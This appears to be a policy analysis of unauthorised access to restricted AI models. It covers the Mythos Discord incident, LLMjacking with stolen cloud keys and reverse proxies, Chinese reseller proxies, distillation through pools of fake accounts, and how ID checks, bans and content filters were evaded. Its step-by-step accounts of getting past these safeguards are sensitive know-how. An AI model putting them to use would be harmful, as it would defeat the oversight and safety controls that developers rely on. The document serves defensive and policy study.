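A stronger argument for Lindner's side than the one he gave is that a careful spy might have gone unnoticed for at least as long as this group did. The group used the model for up to two weeks, and the access still worked when its member demonstrated it to Bloomberg. Anthropic's statement refers to a report of unauthorised access and does not mention discovering it independently, so as far as the record shows, Anthropic learned about the group from a journalist.

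However, the group tried to avoid notice by sending only prompts that wouldn't attract attention. A state looking for software flaws would have had to send the prompts the group avoided. It's hard to know whether those would have set off an alarm. They might have looked out of place coming from a contractor assigned to other work, or like ordinary testing of a model known for its cyber skills.

### Was it a harmless episode?

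On the other reading, a few enthusiasts got early access to a new model and built some websites with it. Security Boulevard reports that the group said it acted out of curiosity, and that its source denied any interest in "wreaking havoc". Kyars, who has no stake in defending the group, thinks the incident was mostly "a permissions bug with better branding". On this view, the incident shows that Anthropic needed better access controls, but it provides very little evidence about whether anyone can control AI models with strong cyber skills.

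Kyars is probably right that this was a failure of entitlement checks. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that Mythos helped the group get in or that they had to defeat any advanced defence.

The only evidence that the episode did no harm is one participant's word. The participant could speak with confidence about their own prompts, but perhaps not about everyone else's. Anthropic could check the participant's account if it, the vendor or a cloud host kept records of the exchanges, but it has not published anything about what the group asked.

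The group's restraint is also less reassuring if they avoided cyber prompts partly for fear of losing access, because it then depended on their belief that Anthropic was watching for such prompts. Anyone who thought nobody was watching, or who expected to lose access soon anyway, would have had less reason to hold back.

The group's members would also not have needed security skills to build attacks with Mythos, only the wish to try. The Next Web reports that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos to look overnight for flaws that let an attacker run programs on someone else's computer remotely, and had working exploits by morning. In another test, the model chained four flaws together to break out of the protections of a web browser and the operating system underneath, which would normally take an expert months. Fry made roughly this point to Underhill, saying that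 even if the users only meant to explore, the incident shows how easily outsiders can reach such systems.

The known harm is close to nothing, but the possible harm was large and depended on the choices of a few people whom Anthropic had not vetted as a group. Whether people call the incident trivial or a disaster tends to reflect which of these harms they are talking about.

### Did the restriction still do its job?

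Tech Brew (2026) questioned the value of a limited rollout when a Discord group could get the model before CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. The comparison is embarrassing, but the restriction was meant to give defenders a head start.

By that standard, the restriction still seems to have achieved something. On the day of Bloomberg's report, Mozilla announced that it had used Mythos to find and repair 271 flaws in its Firefox browser. By the start of June, according to Anthropic, Glasswing partners had found, though not necessarily repaired, more than 10,000 flaws that they rated as high or critical severity. The handful of people who used their unauthorised access to build websites did not undo any of this work. The Next Web similarly concluded that the access undermined the logic of the restricted release without entirely defeating it.

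The incident would be more serious if a hostile government had also gained access. A restriction that keeps out nearly everyone works well against ordinary criminals, because few of them get the tool. It works much less well against a state, which needs only one way in and has the staff to make good use of the tool. The incident therefore weakens the case for relying on an access list against states, even though nobody has shown that a state gained access in this case.

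Gruber argued in Daring Fireball that if Mythos is as dangerous as Anthropic claims, letting a Discord group use it was a colossal mistake, and that if the access was no big deal, Anthropic had exaggerated the danger. The first claim is hard to dispute. The second holds only if the access was harmless because the model is weak, and the reports give no reason to think so. The group says it didn't try anything dangerous, so its experience doesn't show what the model could have done.

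There are other reasons to doubt Anthropic's description of the model. OpenAI's Sam Altman called Anthropic's promotion of Mythos "fear-based marketing" that week, though he runs a competitor, and Lindner wasn't sure how much of the danger was real. Tom's Hardware points out that older models can find many of the same flaws, though more slowly. Mozilla's repairs support Anthropic's description, because an outside organisation had to fix actual flaws in its own browser.

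The incident also came at a politically bad time for Anthropic. The company was suing the US Department of Defense for designating it a supply chain risk, and part of its case was that it tightly controls who can use its most capable models. The day before Bloomberg's report, President Trump had told CNBC that a deal between Anthropic and the Pentagon was "possible". The Next Web observed that the company's opponents in the administration could now point to a group of hobbyists who had used its most restricted model for two weeks.

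## Stolen cloud credentials and hijacked customer accounts

The contractor in the Mythos case had their own login, but an outsider can also steal a paying customer's. Credential hijacking means using a stolen credential to run models on someone else's account. The security industry calls this LLMjacking (LLM for large language model), but also uses the term for taking over model servers that their owners left open to the internet. Many published figures combine the two.

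### From a leaked key to a resold answer

The engineer at the insurance company might paste the firm's Azure key into a program, then upload the program to a public code-sharing site. Thieves run tools that search such sites for keys. Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), from a lawsuit against a group that resold access to AI models, describes this kind of leak as well as intruders taking keys from a company's private systems.

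Gateways are particularly good targets because one can hold a company's keys for several AI providers. LiteLLM, the tool involved in the Mercor breach, is a gateway. *When AI infrastructure becomes the target* (Gund and Maniath, 2026) describes attackers exploiting LiteLLM gateways that were reachable from the internet and harvesting credentials.

The thief then tests the stolen credentials. *LLMjacking* (Brucato, 2024), the report in which the security company Sysdig coined the term, describes a script that checked credentials against ten AI services, including Bedrock, Azure, OpenAI and Anthropic. Without running any real queries, the script found out what each credential allowed and what the usage limits were. Where possible, it also checked whether the customer was logging prompts. The cloud security firm Wiz thinks the thieves held back real queries to avoid detection.

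A thief who wants to sell access can put the working credentials behind a reverse proxy, a server that takes in buyers' requests and forwards each one under a stolen credential. The buyers get their answers without ever seeing the keys, and the victims pay for them. (Proxy resellers in China pass requests through accounts in other names in much the same way.)

The platform has little reason to refuse these requests. The key is valid, the account is in good standing, and the customer is allowed to use the model, so the requests pass the entitlement check that would have stopped Priya. Microsoft alleges that the group it sued sent commands that "mimicked authentic" calls to its service. A platform can still look for sudden jumps in volume or requests from an unfamiliar network, but a customer who has just launched a chatbot may produce both.

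When the cloud provider runs the model, the developer usually can't see the requests, so it might learn of a hijacked account only if the provider or the victim reports it.

### Sysdig's first estimate

In the attack that Brucato describes, the thieves took cloud credentials from a system running a vulnerable version of Laravel, a toolkit for building websites, and tried to use Anthropic's Claude models. Brucato estimated that such an attack could cost a victim over $46,000 a day.

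Brucato calculated that number from Bedrock's quota, rather than taking it from an actual bill. The initial quota for Claude 2 allowed 500,000 tokens (short pieces of text) a minute, at an average price of $0.016 per thousand, which comes to $8 a minute. Brucato assumed a thief who used the whole quota in four regions around the clock, and got $46,080 a day. The estimate shows how much the quota would let a thief spend, but not how much thieves usually spent.

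Later that year Sysdig found thieves using stolen credentials to switch on models that the victims had never enabled. CyberInsider reports more than 85,000 requests to Bedrock on 11 July 2024, and a potential cost of more than $100,000 a day with Claude 3 Opus, then one of the most expensive models. Some of the demand came from people trying to get around bans and sanctions.

### Storm-2139

The best-documented case is Microsoft's lawsuit against a network it calls Storm-2139, because the company set out its allegations in a court filing, though these are still one side's account.

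In late July 2024, Microsoft discovered that someone was using customers' keys to generate prohibited images with DALL-E, an OpenAI model on Azure. Microsoft investigated and found that the keys were stolen. They belonged to several customers, including companies in Pennsylvania and New Jersey. The complaint does not name the companies.

Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) divides the network into creators who wrote the tools, providers who adapted and supplied them, and users. The complaint alleges that Arian Yadegarnia, in Iran, controlled de3u, a program that let people with little technical skill generate images using stolen keys. It links a person in Illinois to the reverse proxy software and a person in Austria to a website in the network's infrastructure. Ricky Yuen, in Hong Kong, allegedly had a version of the proxy for Google's cloud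 and what appeared to be stolen Google credentials. Alan Krysiak, in the United Kingdom, and Phát Phùng Tấn, in Vietnam, allegedly had proxies and stolen credentials that reached Azure and models from several other companies.

Four of the seven users in the complaint allegedly made harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities without their consent. The other three gained access but did not appear to break Microsoft's content rules, and Microsoft identified them only after it first sued. Since Microsoft discovered the scheme through prohibited content, a group that stuck to permitted requests might have gone unnoticed for longer.

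Microsoft's two accounts differ on how the group got the keys. The blog post says members scraped exposed credentials from public sources. The complaint, published the same day, alleges "systematic API Key theft" but says the precise method is unknown for at least some of the keys. It adds that one defendant had been active on a site that trades in breached data.

The hijacking continued until at least 17 September, more than seven weeks after Microsoft discovered it. According to the complaint, it would have lasted longer if Microsoft had not invalidated and replaced the customers' credentials. Cancelling one key is quick, so the delay may have come from finding all the affected customers, or from the group switching to new keys.

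The size of the business is hard to judge. Microsoft alleges that it generated thousands of harmful images. An anonymous email to Microsoft's lawyers described a proxy with over 3,500 users, and CyberScoop's *Microsoft IDs developers behind alleged generative AI hacking-for-hire scheme* mentions a message about a Discord server selling Azure access for more than $100. But suspected members were writing to the lawyers to blame each other, so these tips deserve little weight.

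Microsoft filed the suit in Virginia on 19 December 2024. The court granted a temporary restraining order and a preliminary injunction, which let the company seize a website the group relied on. In February 2025 Microsoft named four of the defendants and said it was preparing criminal referrals. It had dropped its civil claims against the person in Illinois to avoid complicating a possible criminal case. Law360's *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024) lists no outcome, and there is no publicly known final judgment.

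### Decoys, open servers and million-dollar bills

By early 2026 resellers were selling access to AI systems much as an ordinary shop would. *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* (Cohen and Fogel, 2026) describes an operation that found exposed AI systems, checked what they could do and sold access to them. Hackread's *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* reports that it offered access to more than 30 AI providers at 40% to 60% below official prices, and took PayPal and cryptocurrency. The researchers, from Pillar Security, traced the operation to someone using the alias Hecker.

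They also recorded about 35,000 attack sessions between December 2025 and January 2026 on honeypots, decoys that Pillar had set up to look like exposed AI systems. Press reports often link this number to Hecker's operation, but Cohen and Fogel write on a companion page that the sessions came from multiple attackers. The figure shows that many people, or at least many automated scanners, were looking for such systems, but it isn't a count of victims.

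Stolen cloud credentials may also have been a small part of the operation. Wiz's *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* (2026) lists misconfigured software as the way in, and Ollama and MCP servers as the targets. Ollama is a program for running models on one's own hardware, and MCP (Model Context Protocol) servers connect models to a company's files and databases. An open Ollama server gives a thief free computing power, but the thief could have downloaded the weights of its models anyway. If the shop really had access to closed models, it must have got that access some other way, such as through stolen keys.

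The same caution applies to a case that Sysdig presented as a new stage of LLMjacking. *LLMjacking evolved* (Clark, 2026) describes how somebody used an open Ollama server on 12 June to drive an automated hacking tool. The tool used the server's model to choose each step of an attack, from identifying the target's software to extracting passwords. Sysdig could read the tool's instructions because the tool sent them to the model with every request.

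Nobody had stolen a credential in this case, because the server didn't require one. All the targets were private practice systems, and Clark concedes that the tool could be meant for legitimate work. But the tool also requested models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google by name, which Ollama does not offer. Clark infers that the operator built the tool to work with any provider and pointed it at the free server to avoid paying. If so, the operator could presumably have run it with a stolen key for a much stronger model.

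In October, *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (Markovic, 2026) reported that an AI agent had taken over exposed models and used them to steal credentials and mine cryptocurrency. Attackers can therefore use hijacked models to steal the credentials they need to hijack more.

Google's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) describes the largest known losses. Its threat intelligence group and Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, published the report on 2 November, after Mandiant had investigated cases across several cloud and model providers. *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) reports that the victims included banks, retailers, and technology and transport companies in the Americas and Asia Pacific, and that some were charged more than $100,000 in a day.

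*LLMJacking raises the stakes in cyber security* (Tredger, 2026) describes an extreme case from Google's research, in which one attacker made more than 500,000 calls in under eight hours and left the victim with nearly $1 million in charges. That is about $2 a call, so the requests were probably long or the model expensive. The total bill was about twenty times Brucato's worst case for a whole day in 2024.

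Google linked this attacker to an "LLM mixer", a service that pools stolen keys and sells access to them. The service charged around $60 a month for unlimited use, while a legitimate plan cost $100 to $250. Google believes it relied on stolen keys to make a profit.

These are real bills, so they are better evidence than Sysdig's calculation or Pillar's decoys. But the companies that hire Mandiant have already noticed a problem, usually an expensive one, so a thief who made a few hundred model calls a week would rarely show up in this sample. Nobody has published a reliable estimate of how many credentials thieves hold, or of how much model use is theft. The Hacker News' *Google Warns LLMjacking Attacks Are Costing Some Enterprises Up to $1 Million* (2026) and similar stories draw on the same Google report, so they don't confirm it independently.

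The companies that publish these figures also sell protection against the problem. An engineer at the security firm ESET told Tredger that large South African banks and telecoms companies had become primary targets, but acknowledged that there was little data from South Africa.

### What customers have to switch on themselves

Most of the defences are in the customer's hands.

| Defence | What it limits | Who has to act |
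|---|---|---|
| Short-lived tokens in place of keys | How long a stolen credential works | Customer, unless the platform refuses keys |
| Narrow permissions | Which models a stolen credential can call | Customer's administrator |
| Rate quotas | How fast a thief can use the model | Platform sets the default |
| Spending alerts | How long an expensive theft goes unnoticed | Customer |
| Block on enabling new models | Whether a thief can add models the customer never used | Customer's administrator, for most models |
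| Prompt logs | How much investigators can find out later | Customer on Bedrock and Google; Microsoft by default for OpenAI's models on Azure |

Microsoft's complaint shows the problem with leaving credential security to customers. Microsoft advises them to use its identity service for production work, or else to monitor and regularly replace their keys. But keys are the default for most Azure services, so a customer who keeps the default gets a credential that works until somebody replaces it.

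Short-lived tokens reduce the damage but don't prevent it. The victim in Google's example lost more than $100,000 an hour, so even a token that expired after an hour could have been very expensive. Thieves also steal active session tokens, as Tredger notes, and an intruder who controls the machine that requests tokens can request another.

Quotas cap the loss even when nobody is available to respond to an alert. But a busy customer needs a high quota, which still allows a large loss, and a thief who uses all of it locks the customer out. *LLMjacking* (Morin, 2026) recommends shorter credential lifetimes, narrower permissions, and having security teams as well as finance departments review unexpected jumps in spending.

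Bedrock now does less to stop thieves from using new models. In 2024 customers had to request access to each model, though approval was usually quick, and Brucato called this "more of a speed bump" than a security mechanism. Most models are now on by default, so a thief can call newer, more expensive ones unless an administrator has blocked them.

On Bedrock, the standard activity log records that somebody called a model, but customers have to turn on a separate log to record the prompt and the answer. Turning it on may deter some thieves as well as help investigators, because the makers of one popular reverse proxy say that, for "privacy", it won't use any AWS key with prompt logging enabled. But a thief with an administrator's credential could turn the log off.

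On Azure, Microsoft stores prompts to OpenAI's models by default for up to 30 days, unless it has approved the customer to turn off abuse monitoring. A thief using an approved customer's key would get the same exemption.

Customers and developers also want different things from these measures. Spending alerts work well for customers, who mainly want to avoid a huge bill, but a developer worried about dangerous use needs to know who is using the model and why. Someone looking for flaws in one company's software might need only a modest amount of computing, and the cost could go unnoticed among a large bank's ordinary charges.

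### Can a thief reach a restricted model this way?

Which models a thief can use depends on whose credential they steal. With an ordinary Bedrock customer's key, a thief could call most of the models on the platform, but not Claude Mythos Preview, because the customer was not on the allow-list. The thief also could not enable it from the customer's account, as they could an ordinary model, because that decision was made outside the account. This is an advantage of restricted release, since thieves who collect whatever keys they find in public code will mostly find keys belonging to customers without access.

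If someone steals a credential from an approved organisation and its permissions cover the restricted model, the platform will accept the thief as it would the organisation's own staff. Storm-2139 is a partial precedent. Azure's OpenAI service was Limited Access, open only to customers who met Microsoft's criteria, and according to the complaint, the defendants got in through accounts "with generative AI service entitlements". They didn't have to meet the criteria themselves because their victims already had. However, that service had far more customers than Mythos Preview, so there were many more credentials to steal.

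Anthropic has publicly named some of the organisations in Project Glasswing, so a patient attacker could pick a target instead of waiting to find access by chance. The attack would be easier if an approved company sent all its requests through one gateway, because an intruder in the gateway might get access to the restricted model along with everything else.

Foundry accepts only identity tokens for the Mythos models, so a key left in public code would not work for them there. On AWS, a thief could use a long-term key for Mythos Preview until somebody cancelled it. An approved customer could reduce the risk on either platform by limiting access to a few named testers and keeping the model out of shared gateways.

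No published case involves a hijacked credential that reached Mythos or a similarly restricted model, but this is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened. Most of the known hijackings were discovered through large bills, prohibited images or decoys, and a thief who wanted a restricted model for their own use could avoid all three.

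## Resold access through proxies and pools of accounts

Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in mainland China, but local businesses sell access to it and take payment in yuan through WeChat or Alipay. An occupant of an office building in Beijing's university district says six of the building's roughly 30 tenants are such sellers, according to The Information's *How China's Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market*.

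Chinese developers call these proxy resellers "transfer stations". *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China*, by Zilan Qian, a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, describes how the market worked in spring 2026. Qian drew on public posts, desk research and informal conversations, so some of her account is hearsay, and she usually says which parts.

### Suppliers, proxies and customers

The customer sets a program to send requests to the reseller's server instead of Anthropic's. The server forwards each request through an account registered in a country Anthropic allows, then sends back the answer. A programmer in Beijing can therefore appear to Anthropic as a customer in Singapore, and doesn't need a foreign credit card. Singapore had the world's highest use of Claude per person in April 2026, and Qian hints that resold access contributed to this. But many international companies have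 offices there, so the ranking doesn't show how much of Singapore's traffic comes from China.

Resellers buy their accounts from merchants who register or acquire them in bulk. Other suppliers provide payment cards or foreign phone numbers for sign-up checks. Almost nobody handles every step. When a developer bans a reseller's accounts, the suppliers still have stock and the customers still want access. Qian says a new proxy can be running within hours.

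Most customers of resellers are ordinary users, including students, professors, programmers and companies. Some buy wholesale and resell in smaller amounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes more worrying customers. A Chinese app studio used resellers to run more than 4,700 fake personas on dating apps, and an AI platform for life scientists, some of them linked to military institutions, used resellers in its development work.

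Nobody has published a good estimate of the market's size. According to 袁's *Claude封号简史* (2026), a Chinese history of Claude account bans, Anthropic's share prospectus attributes 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 to customers it later found had broken its rules. That would be roughly $1.65 billion to $2.31 billion. But the figure covers every kind of violation and leaves out use that brought in no revenue, such as free trial credits.

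### How the price gets so low

Qian reports that resellers usually charge one yuan, about 14 US cents, for tokens that cost a dollar from Anthropic. Developers in China explain the low price with the phrase "one fish, three meals", meaning that a reseller profits from the same customer in three ways.

Resellers start by getting access for less than the official rate. Their suppliers collect free trial credits, resell other people's unused quota, and use discounts for companies and universities. They also split flat-rate subscriptions among several users, because a $200 monthly plan allows far more use than $200 would buy at the per-token price.

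Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) lists educational accounts, security research programmes and startup organisations as the routes most often exploited to set up fraudulent accounts. US agencies have also described Chinese AI companies buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among developers. Some resellers also use stolen cards or keys, which cost them almost nothing, but it is unknown how much of the supply comes from theft.

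A reseller can also deliver less than the customer paid for, by passing off a cheaper model as a better one or charging for extra tokens. Overcharging is hard to prove because an honest reseller's bills may look inflated too. Resellers switch between accounts to avoid bans, and with each switch the customer can lose the discount for text the model has recently processed.

The third source of income is the conversations themselves. The reseller's server handles every prompt and answer, including programmers' code and corrections, and these are good training material for other models. Several Chinese developers claim that the profit comes from the conversations and that cheap access only brings in customers. When Qian wrote, nobody had verified that resellers systematically sold their logs, or established who bought them.

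The evidence that logs are sold became more specific in September, when Anthropic alleged that the Chinese company SenseTime had bought transcripts of conversations with Claude from data vendors. Anthropic also accused another Chinese developer, MiniMax, of running a proxy service through a shell company. The service offered only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, not MiniMax's own, so Anthropic inferred that it existed to collect training data. The claim that log sales explain the low price of resold access is still hearsay, because nobody has published what the logs sell for.

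A reseller could insert its own commands into the answers that a coding assistant acts on, which would be worse than keeping a copy of the traffic. *What the Middleman Delivers* (2026), a study of relay services, found no confirmed case of this in the requests it tested.

### Do customers get the model they paid for?

*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) is an audit of "shadow APIs", the paper's term for services that sell indirect access to closed models, get around regional blocks and don't disclose where their own access comes from. Most of the researchers work at the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security in Germany.

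The researchers started with papers from two AI conferences held in 2024. Of 92 projects whose code called a commercial language model, 21 used a shadow API. The researchers then searched GitHub for other projects that used the same addresses, and repeated the search until they found no new services. They found 17 services and 187 academic papers that had used them. Anonymous individuals ran 15 of the services, and four services had closed by the time the researchers wrote up the audit.

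The tests of the models cover much less of the market. Between September and December 2025, the researchers examined 24 endpoints in depth, eight models on each of three services. The models came from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, so the results are only indirect evidence about what people in China who buy access to Claude receive.

The main test was fingerprinting, which compares an endpoint's answers to a set of questions with those of known models. Eleven of the 24 endpoints (45.83%) matched a different model from the one advertised, and three more matched the advertised model poorly. The method was right 96% of the time on endpoints the researchers had set up themselves.

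Some of the mismatches look like fraud. For example, the model one service sold as GPT-4o-mini most resembled Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that anyone can download. But in four of the eleven cases, the closest match was larger or newer than the model on sale. The models two services sold as GPT-5 matched GLM-4-9B, another small model, yet scored only about 2 to 8 percentage points below the real GPT-5 on competition mathematics. A model that small should have done much worse, so the fingerprint may have been wrong for those two services.

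The best-known result comes from MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.82% correctly through the official API and about 37% through the shadow APIs. All three shadow endpoints behind the lower score passed the fingerprint test, although Qian cites the result as evidence of model swapping. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the services ran the real model with its reasoning turned off or reduced to save money. That would also explain why all three scored almost equally badly, though a shared supplier could explain it too.

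Paying more didn't protect customers, since price did not predict accuracy across the 24 endpoints. The audit also means that advertised access overstates actual access, because some people who think they have bought a blocked model are using a different model.

### Distillation through pooled accounts

Distillation (training one model on another's outputs) takes many requests, and a reseller's pool of accounts can send them. On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

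One proxy network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. It mixed distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers, so many of the accounts may have had nothing to do with distillation. These networks also spread their accounts across Anthropic's API and other companies' cloud platforms, so no single ban could shut them down.

Anthropic linked the campaigns to the three companies through network addresses, payment patterns and other data attached to the requests. In Moonshot's case, this data matched the public profiles of senior staff. Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

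In June Anthropic told US senators that Alibaba had carried out a larger campaign, with 25,000 fake accounts and nearly 29 million exchanges, as reported by Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*. Its September report accused seven Chinese companies and gave much higher numbers than before for Alibaba, Moonshot and DeepSeek:

| Company | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September |
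|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not accused | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Not accused | Over 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July |
| Xiaomi | Not accused | Over 400,000 in 20 days of March and April |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No count; allegedly ran its own proxy service |
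| SenseTime | Not accused | No count; allegedly bought transcripts |

The numbers cover different periods, and Anthropic may have become better at finding these campaigns, so the table doesn't show exactly how fast distillation grew. Anthropic also alleged that Moonshot and DeepSeek had acted as undisclosed proxies themselves, passing some of their customers' requests to Claude, presenting Claude's answers as their own models' work, and using the exchanges for training.

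The US government made similar accusations. On 23 April Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, issued a memo describing campaigns that used "tens of thousands of proxy accounts", as quoted in ASIS's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’*. A day earlier a House committee had advanced a bill that would publicly list the companies responsible and authorise sanctions against them, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*.

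In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) named six companies in a joint advisory on large-scale distillation by Chinese firms. Five are also on Anthropic's list. The sixth, StepFun, is not, which suggests that the agencies had information from elsewhere, perhaps OpenAI or Google.

However, some of the advisory's dates conflict with the models' release dates. It claims that DeepSeek used models including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. But GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 came out in the second half of 2025, after R1 was already public. The agencies may have meant later versions of the DeepSeek models, but the mistake is a reason not to rely heavily on the advisory's details.

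None of the three companies accused in February had replied publicly when TechInformed covered the story. A research centre at Fudan University in Shanghai saw the White House memo as a sign of American unease about China's progress, particularly its open-source models. Fortune (2026) mentioned Anthropic's complaint alongside its own $1.5 billion copyright settlement. The comparison raises a fair point about consistency, but it has no bearing on whether the campaigns took place.

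Nearly all of the detailed numbers come from Anthropic, which competes with these companies and supports export controls on China. It has not published the underlying logs, and outsiders can't check how it attributed the traffic. The agencies also call distillation "the core" of the Chinese companies' strategy, which is a much stronger claim than saying the companies collected millions of answers. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that the published figures don't measure how much China's AI sector relies on distillation.

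### What happened after each control

Anthropic has never offered Claude to the public in mainland China. New customers need a phone number, an overseas credit card and a matching billing address. People got around these checks early on. By August 2024 members of a Chinese forum were sharing a template for appealing against bans, and by 2025 sellers were offering Claude on the shopping site Taobao.

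On 5 September 2025 Anthropic barred any organisation more than 50% owned by companies based in unsupported regions, wherever the organisation operated. Until then a Chinese company could use Claude openly through a foreign subsidiary. Anthropic's main competitors did not adopt this rule. In July 2026 OpenAI and Google confirmed that they served Singapore subsidiaries of companies including Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, according to 台灣產經新聞網's *數萬假帳號發動「蒸餾攻擊」！OpenAI 與 Anthropic 齊防中企剽竊* (2026), which relays a Financial Times report.

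The ownership rule only stops companies that apply under their own names. Five months after it took effect, Anthropic reported the campaigns by DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, all of which went through proxies. It isn't clear whether the rule pushed the companies towards resellers, because Anthropic didn't publish when the campaigns began.

In April 2026 Anthropic began asking some users for a government photo ID and a live selfie. It asks when its systems detect signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country, and it bans accounts that fail the check. Qian reports that suppliers respond with AI-generated documents and faces, or pay people in poorer countries to pass the check in person. Her evidence for the paid recruits comes partly from informal conversations, but dealers in Cambodia and Kenya have done something similar, gathering iris scans for accounts with Worldcoin, a cryptocurrency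 project, and selling them for less than $30.

The largest distillation campaign that Anthropic has reported began in the same month as these checks. By Anthropic's count, Alibaba's 28.8 million exchanges ran from 22 April to 5 June, or about 640,000 a day. The later figure of 151 million is about 1.6 million a day from May to July. So the checks did not prevent collection on a very large scale. It is unknown whether Alibaba's suppliers defeated them or Anthropic never asked most of these accounts for identification. Qian was still using Claude from mainland China, through a connection that made her appear to be in Singapore, and nobody had asked her for ID.

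Anthropic also banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, again for all kinds of violations, according to 袁. Users appealed about 398,000 of these bans, and Anthropic reversed 42,000. 雷峰网's *独家丨AWS、微软中国迎来「Claude封号潮」* reports a wave of Claude bans in late September at the Chinese operations of AWS and Microsoft. Some accounts supposedly in Singapore were exposed by activity on a Sunday that was an official working day in China. Even so, IANS's *Underground market for Anthropic’s Claude surges in China to circumvent blockage* (2026) described a rapidly expanding market less than two weeks later.

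### Can account checks work when a proxy is in the way?

Qian argues that identity checks, monitoring and bans mostly can't stop resold access. An identity check identifies the person who registered an account, who may be a stranger paid to show their face. Monitoring compares the requests from each account, but a proxy can spread one person's requests over many accounts and mix them with other people's. When the developer bans an account, the user moves to another. She adds that a terrorist who wanted help with a biological weapon could plausibly hide the same way as a programmer who wants cheap tokens.

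Some of the best evidence for her argument comes from Anthropic. In May 2026 it banned the accounts behind the life-science platform and worked with partners to take down the networks that relayed its traffic, but the operator had access again within days. Another account turned out to be a reseller's relay with more than a dozen unrelated customers. One of them used Claude Opus 5 to draft a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool.

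If a reseller delivers the real Claude, Anthropic or its cloud partner still runs the model, and filters can block a dangerous request without knowing who sent it. Qian therefore overstates the case when she writes that developers "do not control inference" for users behind a transfer station. Her claim is true if the reseller swaps in another model.

Several of Anthropic's cases support this. Its biology filter blocked every request for help with a grant application for research that could make the chikungunya virus spread more easily, even though the user worked through a platform built to evade regional blocks. But the filter did not stop Claude from later helping to edit write-ups of the same research. A researcher working on bird flu used only two older, weaker Claude models, which Anthropic attributes to the filters on the stronger ones. Zhipu gave up trying to extract Claude Fable's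 cyber abilities after the safeguards spoiled its results, then switched to an older Claude model and a competitor's model.

Filters reduce the need to know who is asking but don't remove it, because the same question about a toxin can come from someone developing a painkiller or someone developing a weapon. Anthropic concluded that it could safely offer its models' most advanced biological abilities only to users it had vetted.

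Account controls can still be useful without keeping everyone out if they raise the cost of access and limit its scale. But resold tokens cost far less than official ones, which suggests that the controls aren't expensive to get around. The low price also partly reflects poor service, lost privacy and fraud, though, and resellers depend on free credits, discounts and flat-rate plans, all of which the developer can tighten.

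How well the reply works depends on what the excluded person wants. Distillers need a large number of exchanges. At its peak, Alibaba's campaign ran nearly 3 million a day through more than 3,500 accounts, or roughly 850 per account. If Anthropic had caught each account in half the time, Alibaba would have needed about twice as many accounts to collect the same number of exchanges. But a person with one dangerous question needs only one account for an hour, and can easily afford several times the current price.

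So the reply is reasonable for distillation but weak for small-scale misuse. Even for distillation, nobody has shown that the controls have reduced the total volume. The reported volume rose sharply in 2026, though it might have risen more without the controls.

### Have resellers reached restricted models?

No reseller is publicly known to have provided access to a restricted model. Anthropic reported in September that all the distillation campaigns it had found since February targeted models on general release, and that it had seen no attempts against Claude Mythos Preview or Mythos 5.

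Reselling access doesn't suit restricted models well. A reseller can replace thousands of ordinary accounts because almost anyone can register one, but an account with access to Mythos has to come from an approved organisation. The reseller would need a stolen credential or a dishonest employee there, and sharing the access among many customers would make it easier to notice. An advertisement for cheap Mythos access also wouldn't show that the seller had it, since the seller could be passing off another model.

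Anthropic's statement covers only what it could observe, which by default leaves out traffic on Amazon Bedrock.

Claude Fable 5, which is public, is the same model as the restricted Mythos 5 with safety classifiers added. The NSA, CISA and FBI allege in their advisory that Moonshot extracted "significant" data from Fable 5 to train its Kimi-K3 model. Anthropic's report from the same month mentions only one distillation case involving a Fable or Mythos model, which appears to be Zhipu's failed attempt. If the agencies are right, Moonshot trained Kimi-K3 on answers from the same model that Anthropic restricts as Mythos 5, except those the classifiers blocked.

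## Early-access lists: choosing partners, supervising vendors and withdrawing access

A reseller who wanted to offer a restricted model would need help from somebody inside an approved organisation, and each approval adds people who could give it. On 13 April, eight days before Bloomberg reported the Discord group's access, David Lindner of Contrast Security predicted in Fortune (2026) that Claude Mythos Preview would not stay secret for long because so many people could use it. He later told Quiroz-Gutierrez that about 40 approved companies probably meant thousands of people.

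### How the risk grows with the list

Suppose n people have access to a model, and each has the same probability p of leaking it, regardless of what the others do. Leaking could mean selling a login, lending it to a friend or losing it to a thief. One person keeps their access safe with probability 1 − p, so all n people do so with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one leak is therefore:

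1 − (1 − p)^n

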